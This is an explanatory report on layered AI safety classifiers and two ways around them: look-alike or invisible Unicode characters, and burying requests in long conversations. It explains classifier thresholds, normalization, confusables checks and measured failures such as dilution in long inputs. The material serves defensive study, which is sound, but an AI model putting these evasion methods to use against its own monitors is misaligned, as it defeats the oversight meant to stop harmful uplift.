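# Altered characters and long conversations as ways around layered AI safety classifiers: the public evidence

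## Layered safety classifiers, character codes and long conversations

A safety classifier is an AI system that checks the messages between a user and a larger AI model for harmful requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, run several such classifiers around their strongest models, mainly to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The protected systems are large language models, programs that are trained on an enormous amount of text and write their answers one small piece at a time. Much of the information they can provide is also available in textbooks and through search engines, so the companies worry mostly about uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give.

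Accounts of people getting past these classifiers often describe writing a request in look-alike or unusual characters, or burying it in a very long conversation. Neither method is new. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the company's research, gave very long prompts and odd styles of writing as its two examples of how users trick a model into harmful answers. Whether such methods defeat a modern set of classifiers depends on what each part of the system reads.

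### One message through a protected system

When someone asks Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, about a laboratory technique, the first check happens before the model starts writing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs its classifiers on every request, and they cover everything the model reads, including the typed message, stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. So text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A classifier that checks only what the model reads is an input classifier.

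When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model may answer it instead. Anthropic currently passes blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5 and blocked questions about offensive hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user of the switch. The weaker model has its own safeguards and is less capable of giving dangerous help. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, get no answer from any model.

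If the first check lets the message through, it goes to the main model, whose training to refuse dangerous requests is the second safeguard. Its advantage over any outside check is that it draws on the whole conversation and the model's full ability to interpret it. For a long time, though, it was a weak defence on its own. When Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. (Anthropic had filled the set with attacks that work well on current models, so the 14% doesn't indicate the refusal rate in ordinary traffic.) Trained refusals have improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

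The third check is on the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's system, describes an output classifier that reads only what the model writes. It gives a new score after every token (a piece of text, often part of a word) and stops the answer as soon as a score is too high, so the user may see an answer break off partway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and resumes if it is not. OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which a fast classifier scans every conversation only to check whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes what it flags to a slower, more thorough classifier.

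The last layer reviews traffic after the model has answered. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. This review can reveal patterns that no check on a single conversation could, but it comes too late to block the answers, so the provider is left to act against the account. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. The results also affect the live checks. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk, and Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it tunes the safeguards on its Opus models.

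Layering safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. Each safeguard can be imperfect because another may catch what it misses. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect by taking a sample of prompts from their red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) and running them against models with progressively more safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues think the starting rate was low because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the safeguards that even a model with no safety training often failed to give the harmful answer.

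Multiple layers add protection only to the extent that they fail on different requests. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason.

### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

Inside, a classifier produces a number. The input classifier of Sharma and colleagues is itself a language model with extra training. Software wraps the request in a template that describes the task, the classifier predicts the verdict that should come next, and the probability it gives to "harmful" can serve as the score. Their output classifier has a small added component that computes a raw value $z_t$ after each token $t$ of the answer, and a standard function squeezes that value into the range from 0 to 1:

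$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a value of 2 gives 0.88, and a value of −4 gives about 0.02. The system blocks the answer at the first token where $p_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ that the company chose.

The classifier is trained to predict, from only the opening of an answer, whether the full answer will be harmful, and its score is that prediction. Because nobody can take back words the user has already read, the highest score so far is what counts, so a long harmless answer has many chances to be flagged by mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, describes one classifier that smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single outlier does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

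Where to put the threshold is a decision about which mistakes to prefer. A miss is a harmful case that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is a harmless case that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the first and increases the second. Take an invented day of traffic with a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones, and one classifier at three settings:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Misses | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
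|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

At the middle setting, the classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, but harmful requests are so rare that more than 99 of every 100 people it blocks have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason to offer blocked users a weaker model instead of a bare refusal, and not to ban anyone over one flag. The table also shows that moving from the high to the middle setting blocks 450 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught, while moving from middle to low blocks 5,000 more.

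Ten harmful requests got past the input classifier at the middle setting. If the main model refuses 80% of those and the output classifier stops half of the rest, one of the original hundred requests gets a harmful answer. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If whatever got the requests past the input classifier also gets them past the other two layers, all ten get harmful answers.

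Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). OpenAI scores one of its jailbreak tests over a budget of $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Outside a test, the failed attempts leave a trail on the attacker's account that the later review can use.

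In practice, companies choose thresholds by weighing missed jailbreaks against false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under fixed limits. On everyday multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the share blocked by at most half a percentage point. An earlier prototype, tuned with robustness as the priority, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. The later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

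Anthropic has since deliberately moved some way back towards caution. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the first data from the launch, it found that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

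SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards for both kinds of error, using one set of requests it should refuse and another it should answer. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the first set and allowed 95.3% of the second. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. The newer system therefore wrongly allowed about half as many requests (17.1%, down from 33.8%) but wrongly refused more than four times as many (4.7%, up from 1%).

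Moving a classifier's threshold only trades false alarms against misses. To reduce both, a company has to improve the classifier's scores, which takes retraining. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, spelled out harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous material, but it gave no figure for misses. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower safety margin.

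### Character codes, tokens and the context window

Computers store text as numbers, and nearly all of them now use the same numbering, the Unicode Standard. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Introduction* to the standard, each character has a name and a number, called its code point. The standard identifies characters and leaves their shapes to fonts. The Latin capital A, the Greek capital alpha and the Cyrillic capital A look identical in most fonts but have different code points, for good reasons. For example, the lower-case Greek letter looks different from the Latin one. Characters that look the same but have different code points are called homoglyphs. There is room for many of them among the 172,808 characters in version 18.0 of September 2026, a count given in the Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026). Some characters are invisible, and the Consortium's announcements also mention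 research in which sequences of invisible characters were used to attack AI applications. Normalization removes some of this variety by rewriting text so that equivalent characters share one standard code.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that the developers compiled from character sequences common in ordinary writing. Before the model sees a text, a program splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the list. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare word, a misspelling or a word with one foreign letter is usually split into several. The guide site AI Toolbox puts the average for recent Claude models at about 0.555 words per token, counting punctuation and spaces. A change that a human reader would never notice can therefore give the model a quite different sequence of numbers. Large models often work out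 the intended word anyway, presumably because their training text was full of typing errors and mixed scripts, but a smaller model may fail to do so.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Context windows have grown fast. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Fable 5 and a million for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates a million tokens to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The model itself retains nothing between turns, so the software resends the whole conversation each time, along with instructions, files and search results that the user may never have looked at. When the window is nearly full, a summary replaces the older text, and details can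 get lost. A classifier can read everything at every turn, which costs money, or read less and risk missing what an innocent-looking last message refers to. In OpenAI's test conversations about self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can.

### When the model understands what the classifier did not recognise

Both evasions rely on the classifier and the main model being separate systems that may interpret the same conversation differently. If the classifier treats a request as noise or small talk but the model interprets it correctly, the request goes through and the model can answer it. Altered characters give the classifier tokens that resemble nothing it learned to flag. A long conversation can hide a request even when every word is plain, because the dangerous part is a tiny share of the text or depends for its meaning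 on something much earlier.

Cost is one source of the gap, because a company has to run its classifiers on all traffic and so wants them small. In the older setup that Cunningham and colleagues examined, the input classifier was based on Claude Haiku 3.5, the smallest model in its family, and the output classifier was smaller still. The model they protected was the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7. Larger classifiers do seem to work better. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also showed less difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack.

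A classifier that is given only half of an exchange can also misclassify it, even if the classifier is as capable as the model. Cunningham and colleagues found answers that looked harmless by themselves but were harmful in light of the preceding conversation, so they moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with what led to it.

An attacker can widen the gap only so far. A disguise heavy enough to hide a request from the classifier can also impair the main model's work, and Cunningham and colleagues found that disguises do make that work worse, though by very different amounts. Even if a disguised question gets through, a plain answer still has to pass the output check. To make it harder for attackers to disguise the answer too, Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block requests that try to set up a coded reply. They also trained on translations,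 paraphrases, known jailbreak styles and long multi-turn attacks, so the training data may now include disguises that once worked, but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch new ones.

The main model can fail too. It can read an odd text and still not apply its refusal training, because that training consisted mostly of normal text. A single disguise may therefore weaken two layers at once. Both methods already worked this way before companies had classifiers.

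### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain failures

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, but published figures differ in which safeguards they cover. For instance, the jailbreak scores in the robustness chapter of OpenAI's system card are for the model without classifiers, while other tests in the same document attack the whole system. A success rate against the model alone is therefore weak evidence of the success rate against the whole system, and vice versa.

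Jailbreaks also differ greatly in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, as if the safeguards were absent. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, from a source reliable enough to trust without being able to check it. Anthropic adds a third category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier but reaches only material in the safety margin that was probably harmless anyway. A wider margin produces more minor jailbreaks, so a bare count of jailbreaks can make a cautious system look worse than a lax one.

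In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Usage is not quite settled, since OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, and Anthropic listed prompt injection among the techniques that worked in a public jailbreaking contest. The distinction still matters when reading test results. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections in one of OpenAI's tests, but that figure does not measure how well it withstands a user who wants something dangerous.

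In a plain refusal failure, someone asks openly for something the system ought to withhold, and the system provides it because the model's training did not cover the case or the classifier's score fell just short of the threshold. The 17.1% of requests that Astra's safeguards let through in SecureBio's test belong here, because the test measured how well the safeguards recognised harmful requests, not how well they resisted tricks. In practice, these failures can be hard to distinguish from jailbreaks. Some of the testers whom Sharma and colleagues recruited did best by rewording a harmful question until it looked ordinary. This is a jailbreak if the answer is still dangerous, but if the rewording has also made the answer harmless, the classifier made no mistake in letting it pass.

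## Look-alike characters and the Unicode standard's defences

The Unicode Standard deliberately gives look-alike letters separate codes. In a technical note on how Unicode encodes Latin, Greek and Cyrillic, Whistler (2023) points out that readers regard these as different writing systems and that all the significant earlier encodings kept them apart. A standard that merged them could not have handled existing text. Merging would also make it hard to convert between capitals and lower case, because software would have to work out the language before it could convert a shared capital. One old standard for mobile phones did merge Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes, and it left out lower-case Greek.

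By contrast, Unicode gives each Chinese character one code for China, Japan and Korea, because readers in all three countries regard the characters as shared.

### Fake web addresses

Look-alike letters became a security problem when web addresses opened up to other alphabets. In February 2002, while that change was still being prepared, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher warned in the magazine Communications of the ACM that a criminal could register a copy of a bank's address with a few Russian letters in it and collect the passwords of everyone who followed the link. To prove it, they registered microsoft.com with a Russian c and o. They had in mind a hoax from April 2000, when a fake Bloomberg news page about a takeover pushed a company's shares up by 31%, even though the page's address was only a string of numbers.

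Gabrilovich and Gontmakher also considered remedies. Banning names that mix alphabets would be simple but would block legitimate names, and many users would find it intrusive if browsers coloured every foreign letter. They thought marking only suspicious names, such as those that mix alphabets within a single word, would be friendlier, and suggested that browsers also check an address against similar-looking ones. Today's defences still use similar methods.

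International domain names arrived in 2003. CircleID's *IDN and Homographs Spoofing* recounts that the technical rules already suggested programs show users when a name contains several scripts (writing systems), but that somebody soon demonstrated a fake PayPal address with a Cyrillic a. The Unicode Consortium had begun drafting a report on such risks in October 2004. It has not maintained that report since 2014, and its current advice on look-alikes is in a separate technical standard. The Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* says people often overstate the danger, since most phishing relies on persuasion or on misleading names in plain letters, such as secure-wellsfargo.com.

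A fake address fools a person who sees the familiar shape of a character and misses its unfamiliar code. A safety classifier that reads text receives only the codes, so a table of characters that look alike to people covers only some of the characters that might confuse it. British and American government institutes report character substitution in their tests of AI safeguards, and it also came up in a disputed claim about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

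### What normalization changes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) deals with a problem that arises in ordinary text, where the same text can have several valid encodings. The letter ä can be one character or a plain a followed by a separate umlaut. Unicode treats these two forms as canonically equivalent because they represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, or the joined letters ﬁ and a separate f and i.

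To normalize a text, a program first breaks every character into its parts, then sorts the accents and other marks on each letter into a fixed order. Two of the four normalization forms, NFC and NFKC, then rejoin letters and marks where a combined character exists. NFKD and NFKC also replace compatibility variants with their ordinary equivalents.

The table shows what each form does to three pieces of text. The third is the company name "paypal" with its first Latin a (U+0061) replaced by the Cyrillic а (U+0430).

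| Form | ä | 10⁵ | "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | a + separate umlaut | 10⁵ | unchanged |
| NFC | ä | 10⁵ | unchanged |
| NFKD | a + separate umlaut | 105 | unchanged |
| NFKC | ä | 105 | unchanged |

None of the normalization forms corrects the company name, because normalization only merges different encodings or variants of the same character. In Unicode, the Cyrillic letter is a correctly encoded letter of another alphabet. The two K forms also change 10⁵ (a hundred thousand) to 105. The standard warns that these forms "must not be blindly applied" to arbitrary text, partly because some of the distinctions they erase carry meaning in mathematics.

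Normalization is still useful. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (2010), a draft of a report it later stopped maintaining, says that NFKC removes most opportunities for visual spoofing in domain names. But joining two normalized texts can produce text that isn't normalized, because an accent at the start of the second can attach to the last letter of the first. Software that assembles a conversation from messages, files and search results therefore has to check the joins again.

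### The confusables and mixed-script checks

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to compare names by appearance. It comes with a data file, confusables.txt, that assigns each look-alike a standard character or sequence, its prototype. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, puts the number of characters in the file at about 6,565. A program uses the file to compute a "skeleton" for each of two names, and the names count as confusable if the skeletons are identical:

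$$\text{skeleton}(X) = \text{skeleton}(Y)$$

For "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter, the computation goes as follows:

1. The program converts the name to NFD, which changes nothing here.
2. It removes characters that are normally invisible. There are none.
3. It replaces every character with its prototype. The Cyrillic letter becomes a Latin a, and the other five letters stay as they are.
4. It applies NFD again, in case the replacements need it. Nothing changes.

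The result is "paypal" in Latin letters throughout. The genuine name has the same skeleton, so the program has found a match that normalization could not find. (If a name contains Arabic or Hebrew, the program first puts the characters into the order in which they appear on screen.)

The standard explicitly rules out using skeletons to clean text, even for names. The digit 1 has the lower-case letter l as its prototype, so the 11 in a temperature of 11 degrees would turn into two letters. A character can also look like one letter but stand for another. The long s of old books, ſ, looks like an f, so the confusables file maps it to f, while NFKC turns it into an ordinary s. The 31 disagreements in paultendo's title are of this kind.

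A confusables check also needs something to compare a name with. A domain registry has a list of existing names, but there is no such list for everything a person might type into a chat. The mixed-script check works without one. Unicode records the scripts in which each character $c$ occurs, and the standard builds from this record a set $A(c)$ of writing systems that the character fits. For a string $s$, the program takes what all the sets have in common:

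$$R(s) = \bigcap_{c \in s} A(c)$$

If $R(s)$ is empty, no single writing system covers the whole string, so the string is mixed-script. The altered "paypal" is mixed-script because its Cyrillic letter fits only Cyrillic, while p, y and l fit Latin. Digits and most punctuation fit every script, so they never make a string mixed-script. Japanese counts as one writing system, although it ordinarily combines several scripts.

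The check does not catch a word written entirely in the wrong alphabet, such as the standard's example of "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters. A further test looks for such words, but according to the standard, it is likely to flag many legitimate strings because Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes.

Programs can also choose how much mixing of scripts to allow. The strictest of six levels allows only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. A middle level lets Latin appear with any one other widely used script except Greek and Cyrillic, the two that resemble it most. The loosest levels accept names like Toys-Я-Us. All of these rules are for identifiers, such as domain names and user names. Rejecting a name does little harm because the person can pick another, but a program can't reasonably ask someone writing a paragraph to do the same.

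### Why a few odd letters disturb a classifier

The ordinary "paypal" is probably one or two tokens. With the Cyrillic letter in it, the word splits into shorter tokens, perhaps "p", the Cyrillic letter and the rest of the word. If such sequences hardly ever appeared in a classifier's training examples, the classifier has little basis for classifying them.

The most detailed recent measurements come from studies of AI-text detectors, classifiers that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared the three-character sequences in passages before and after homoglyph substitution. The similarity was 0.12, where 1 means identical, although the passages would have looked the same to a reader.

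Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested whether familiarity with altered text makes a difference. They trained one version of a detector on a collection that included passages with altered characters, and another on a cleaned copy of the collection. Cleaning turned many altered passages back into exact duplicates of their originals, which then dropped out, so the second detector had seen far fewer alterations. Each version then judged a separate test set, once as it stood and once after cleaning. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written passages, the detectors caught these shares of the machine-written ones:

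| Training text | Test text left as it was | Test text cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

The detector tested on altered text without having been trained on it performed worst. Either remedy alone recovered most of the loss, and using both worked best. This is good evidence that a lack of training on altered text is a large part of the problem, at least for this kind of classifier.

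Altered characters can also cause false positives. Shill and Nandi applied the same changes to human writing, because grammar tools and formatting often change characters without the writer's knowledge. One simple detector, set to flag 1% of human documents, flagged 98% of those containing invisible characters. Cleaning the text brought the rate back to 1%. A safety classifier might likewise block a harmless question pasted from a badly formatted file. However, these detectors mostly measure how predictable a text is, and a classifier trained to recognise dangerous subjects might not react as strongly.

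Safety classifiers also have trouble with disguised text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a small, ready-made safety classifier for Russian and English, reports that the classifier performs worse on heavily obfuscated text.

A large language model may still interpret the altered text correctly. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write exam questions that students can read and chatbots cannot. The most popular models often recognised a homoglyph and replaced it with the original character, though they failed on some characters. The surrounding words probably help a great deal, since a model can infer which company an altered name refers to when the text also mentions logging in, a password and a payment.

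That ability has limits. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as moderators of Chinese text and found that visually altering the characters lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average, with more misses and more false positives. The loss is fairly modest, so the models evidently still understood much of the altered text. The result also shows that the problem extends to Chinese, where a table that converts Cyrillic and Greek letters into Latin ones doesn't help.

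### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to clean text before the classifier reads it. NFC has almost no downside, since it only merges encodings that should look the same anyway, but it leaves homoglyphs unchanged. Undoing those requires a table of replacements, and a bigger table is not necessarily better. Shill and Nandi tested a hand-picked table of 47 pairs and the Consortium's full list. The full list removed 98% of the substituted characters and the small table only 62%, but the small table restored the detectors to between 86% and 104% of their normal performance, while the full list did not restore it. The full list also made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag unaltered human writing more often, which the small table did in none. The full list probably does this damage because it also rewrites characters that were correct to begin with, like the digit 1.

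Invisible characters are hard to filter out because some languages need them. In a Persian example from *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, an invisible character distinguishes "a letter" from "names of". Without another one, the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" displays incorrectly. The cleaning procedure of Mady and colleagues deletes all invisible formatting characters. It also strips accents, so "résumé" becomes "resume". They limit their claims to English, where these losses matter least. A worldwide service would need gentler rules for some languages, and each exception would leave some alterations that the cleaning doesn't undo.

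Normalization leaves most program code unchanged, because none of the four forms alters ASCII text. Other kinds of cleaning are riskier. Shill and Nandi's procedure reduces every run of spaces to a single space, which is harmless in an essay but would break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to determine the program's structure.

A company can avoid much of this damage by cleaning only the classifier's copy of the text and giving the main model the original. The user's formula or program then arrives intact, and a cleaning error can affect only the classifier's verdict. However, such an error could hide something from the classifier that remains in the main model's copy. Scoring both copies and acting on the higher score would reduce that risk, but it would take roughly twice the computing power and produce some additional false positives.

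Training on altered text leaves users' spelling unchanged, and it helps with changes that no table can reverse. But developers can only train on alterations they have thought of. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, discusses this limit more openly than most papers. Its developers trained on several kinds of altered text and added a cleaning step that leaves web addresses and numbers unchanged. The step helped in their tests, but they note that it partly reverses changes they had made themselves, so the tests don't establish how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

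The remaining option is to leave the text alone and treat odd mixtures of scripts as a warning sign. In much of the world, people routinely put English abbreviations and product names into Arabic or Russian sentences, so checking whole messages for mixed scripts would flag many ordinary ones. Checking for mixed scripts within single words, as Gabrilovich and Gontmakher suggested for browsers, would flag far fewer.

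Even that would cause trouble in the subjects that safety classifiers monitor most closely. Biologists write TGFβ, which mixes Latin and Greek letters, for a common signalling protein. The abbreviation for a microgram, µg, can also cause problems. The Unicode Consortium keeps the micro sign separate from the Greek letter mu because older encodings did, and the micro sign can be used with any script, so µg passes the mixed-script check. However, NFKC replaces the micro sign with the Greek letter. If a program normalizes the text before checking scripts, it will flag µg as mixed-script, even in an ordinary dose of medicine.

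A word that mixes scripts therefore isn't enough reason to block anyone, though it may justify a second check. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* recommends a similar approach for names, in which a flag is one factor among several and people can appeal. In a cascade, a strange mixture could send a message to the slower, more capable classifier, which is more likely to interpret the altered words correctly. Shill and Nandi mention a detector that also gives its classifier the difference between the raw and the cleaned text. The classifier can then learn to give little weight to a Greek letter in the name of a protein and more to a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English verb.

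## Safety tests in long conversations

Researchers first documented that long inputs can weaken safeguards by studying models' own refusals. In 2024, Anthropic's study of "many-shot jailbreaking" showed that a very long prompt could override a model's training to refuse. In 2025, *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, by Shah, Wu and colleagues, found that long harmless text around a request could also weaken refusals. The problem also affects ordinary use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

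As with jailbreak scores, some published results on long conversations measure the main model's refusals and others measure separate classifiers.

### Why classifiers miss more in long texts

Some classifiers process only part of a long text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a guardrail (a safety classifier around a model) that reads only 256 tokens. In one test, each input was a source passage followed by a question and an answer to check. The limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and in all longer ones. The test was about made-up facts, but the same limit would also cut off a dangerous request in that position.

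A classifier that does read everything can still give the harmful part too little weight. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A basic linear probe gives each token $j$ a score $v_j$ and takes the mean over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with a mean score above 0. If the text has 100 tokens, the mean is 0.2 and the probe flags it. If the text has 10,000 tokens, including the same 20 harmful ones, the mean is about −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag it.

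Classifiers that are themselves language models have a similar problem, although they don't simply take averages. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 open guardrails, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. It took short texts already labelled safe or unsafe and surrounded them with harmless Wikipedia passages, increasing the total length in steps from 256 words to about 33,000. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe texts they passed fell by only about one point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard still caught 69% of unsafe texts at the greatest length, down from 84% at the shortest, but two others caught practically none.

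In that test, the text got longer and the harmful share got smaller at the same time. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues also filled whole inputs with copies of the unsafe text. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution. The team also found dilution inside six of the guardrails, where the unsafe passage's weight in the final decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Detection also fell sharply when the filler was real chats or program code instead of Wikipedia text.

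Harmless text may also push a classifier towards a "safe" verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) found that adding harmless documents made guardrails wrongly flag fewer innocent questions but also miss more harmful ones. The paper suggests that guardrails may associate informational text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated.

In other conversations there is no harmful passage to find. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a class of conversations that break the rules as a whole although each exchange looks acceptable. If $g(t_i)$ is the risk score of exchange $i$ on its own and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

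$$\max_i \, g(t_i) < \tau$$

and a classifier that looks at one exchange at a time never blocks anything. A message like "and how much would I need?" has no dangerous content until someone looks up what "it" was.

Giving the classifier the earlier conversation as well can bring dilution back. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. They set the threshold each time so that the classifier halted 5% of harmless conversations. With the history, it missed more attacks in five of six test sets, and in one of them the share missed rose from 28% to 59%. A classifier probably needs to be trained on long conversations to use them well.

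Rereading is also expensive. If every exchange adds $L$ tokens, a classifier that rereads the whole conversation at each of $n$ exchanges processes

$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{L\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 400 exchanges, that is about 200 times as much as reading each exchange once. Storing earlier computations avoids much of the repetition but takes memory. Even without any rereading, monitoring all traffic with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Probes are far cheaper because the main model has already computed the activity they read.

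### How false positives add up

False positives add up over a conversation in the same way as an attacker's repeated attempts. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share $p$ of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in $n$ harmless exchanges is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, the chance of an interruption in a conversation of 400 exchanges is about 18%. The last column below gives the error rate per exchange that would keep that chance at 1%.

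| Exchanges in the conversation | Chance of a wrong block at 0.05% per exchange | Error rate needed to keep that chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 18.1% | 0.0025% |

To cut the share of harmless exchanges wrongly blocked from 0.05% to 0.0025% without a better classifier, a company has to raise the threshold score for blocking. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful exchanges follow the same curve centered on 4.5. A threshold of 3.29 wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges and catches 89% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 4.06 reduces wrong blocks to 0.0025% but catches only 67% of harmful exchanges.

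Real errors are not independent. A virologist may have several harmless requests blocked in one afternoon, while someone planning a holiday never has any blocked. At an error rate of 0.05%, the average is 0.2 wrong blocks per 400 exchanges whether or not the errors cluster, but clustering means that fewer conversations are affected and each of those has more wrong blocks. Repeated checks also work against attackers, since someone who needs many harmful answers gives the classifier many chances to catch one. Those extra chances help less if a disguise that works once keeps working.

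Kramár and colleagues measured the trade-off on separate classifiers designed to detect cyberattack requests. They trained probes on short texts, then tested them on prompts padded with program code. The prompts in the harmless set were close to a million tokens long. The first four classifiers below differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
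|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted mean of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over a short run of tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens in a long prompt dilutes the signal from an attack, while taking the highest score lets one odd token among a million flag a harmless prompt. Averaging over short runs of neighbouring tokens mostly avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues chose that design for further work. Training an attention probe directly on long texts also worked well but took 22 times as much compute.

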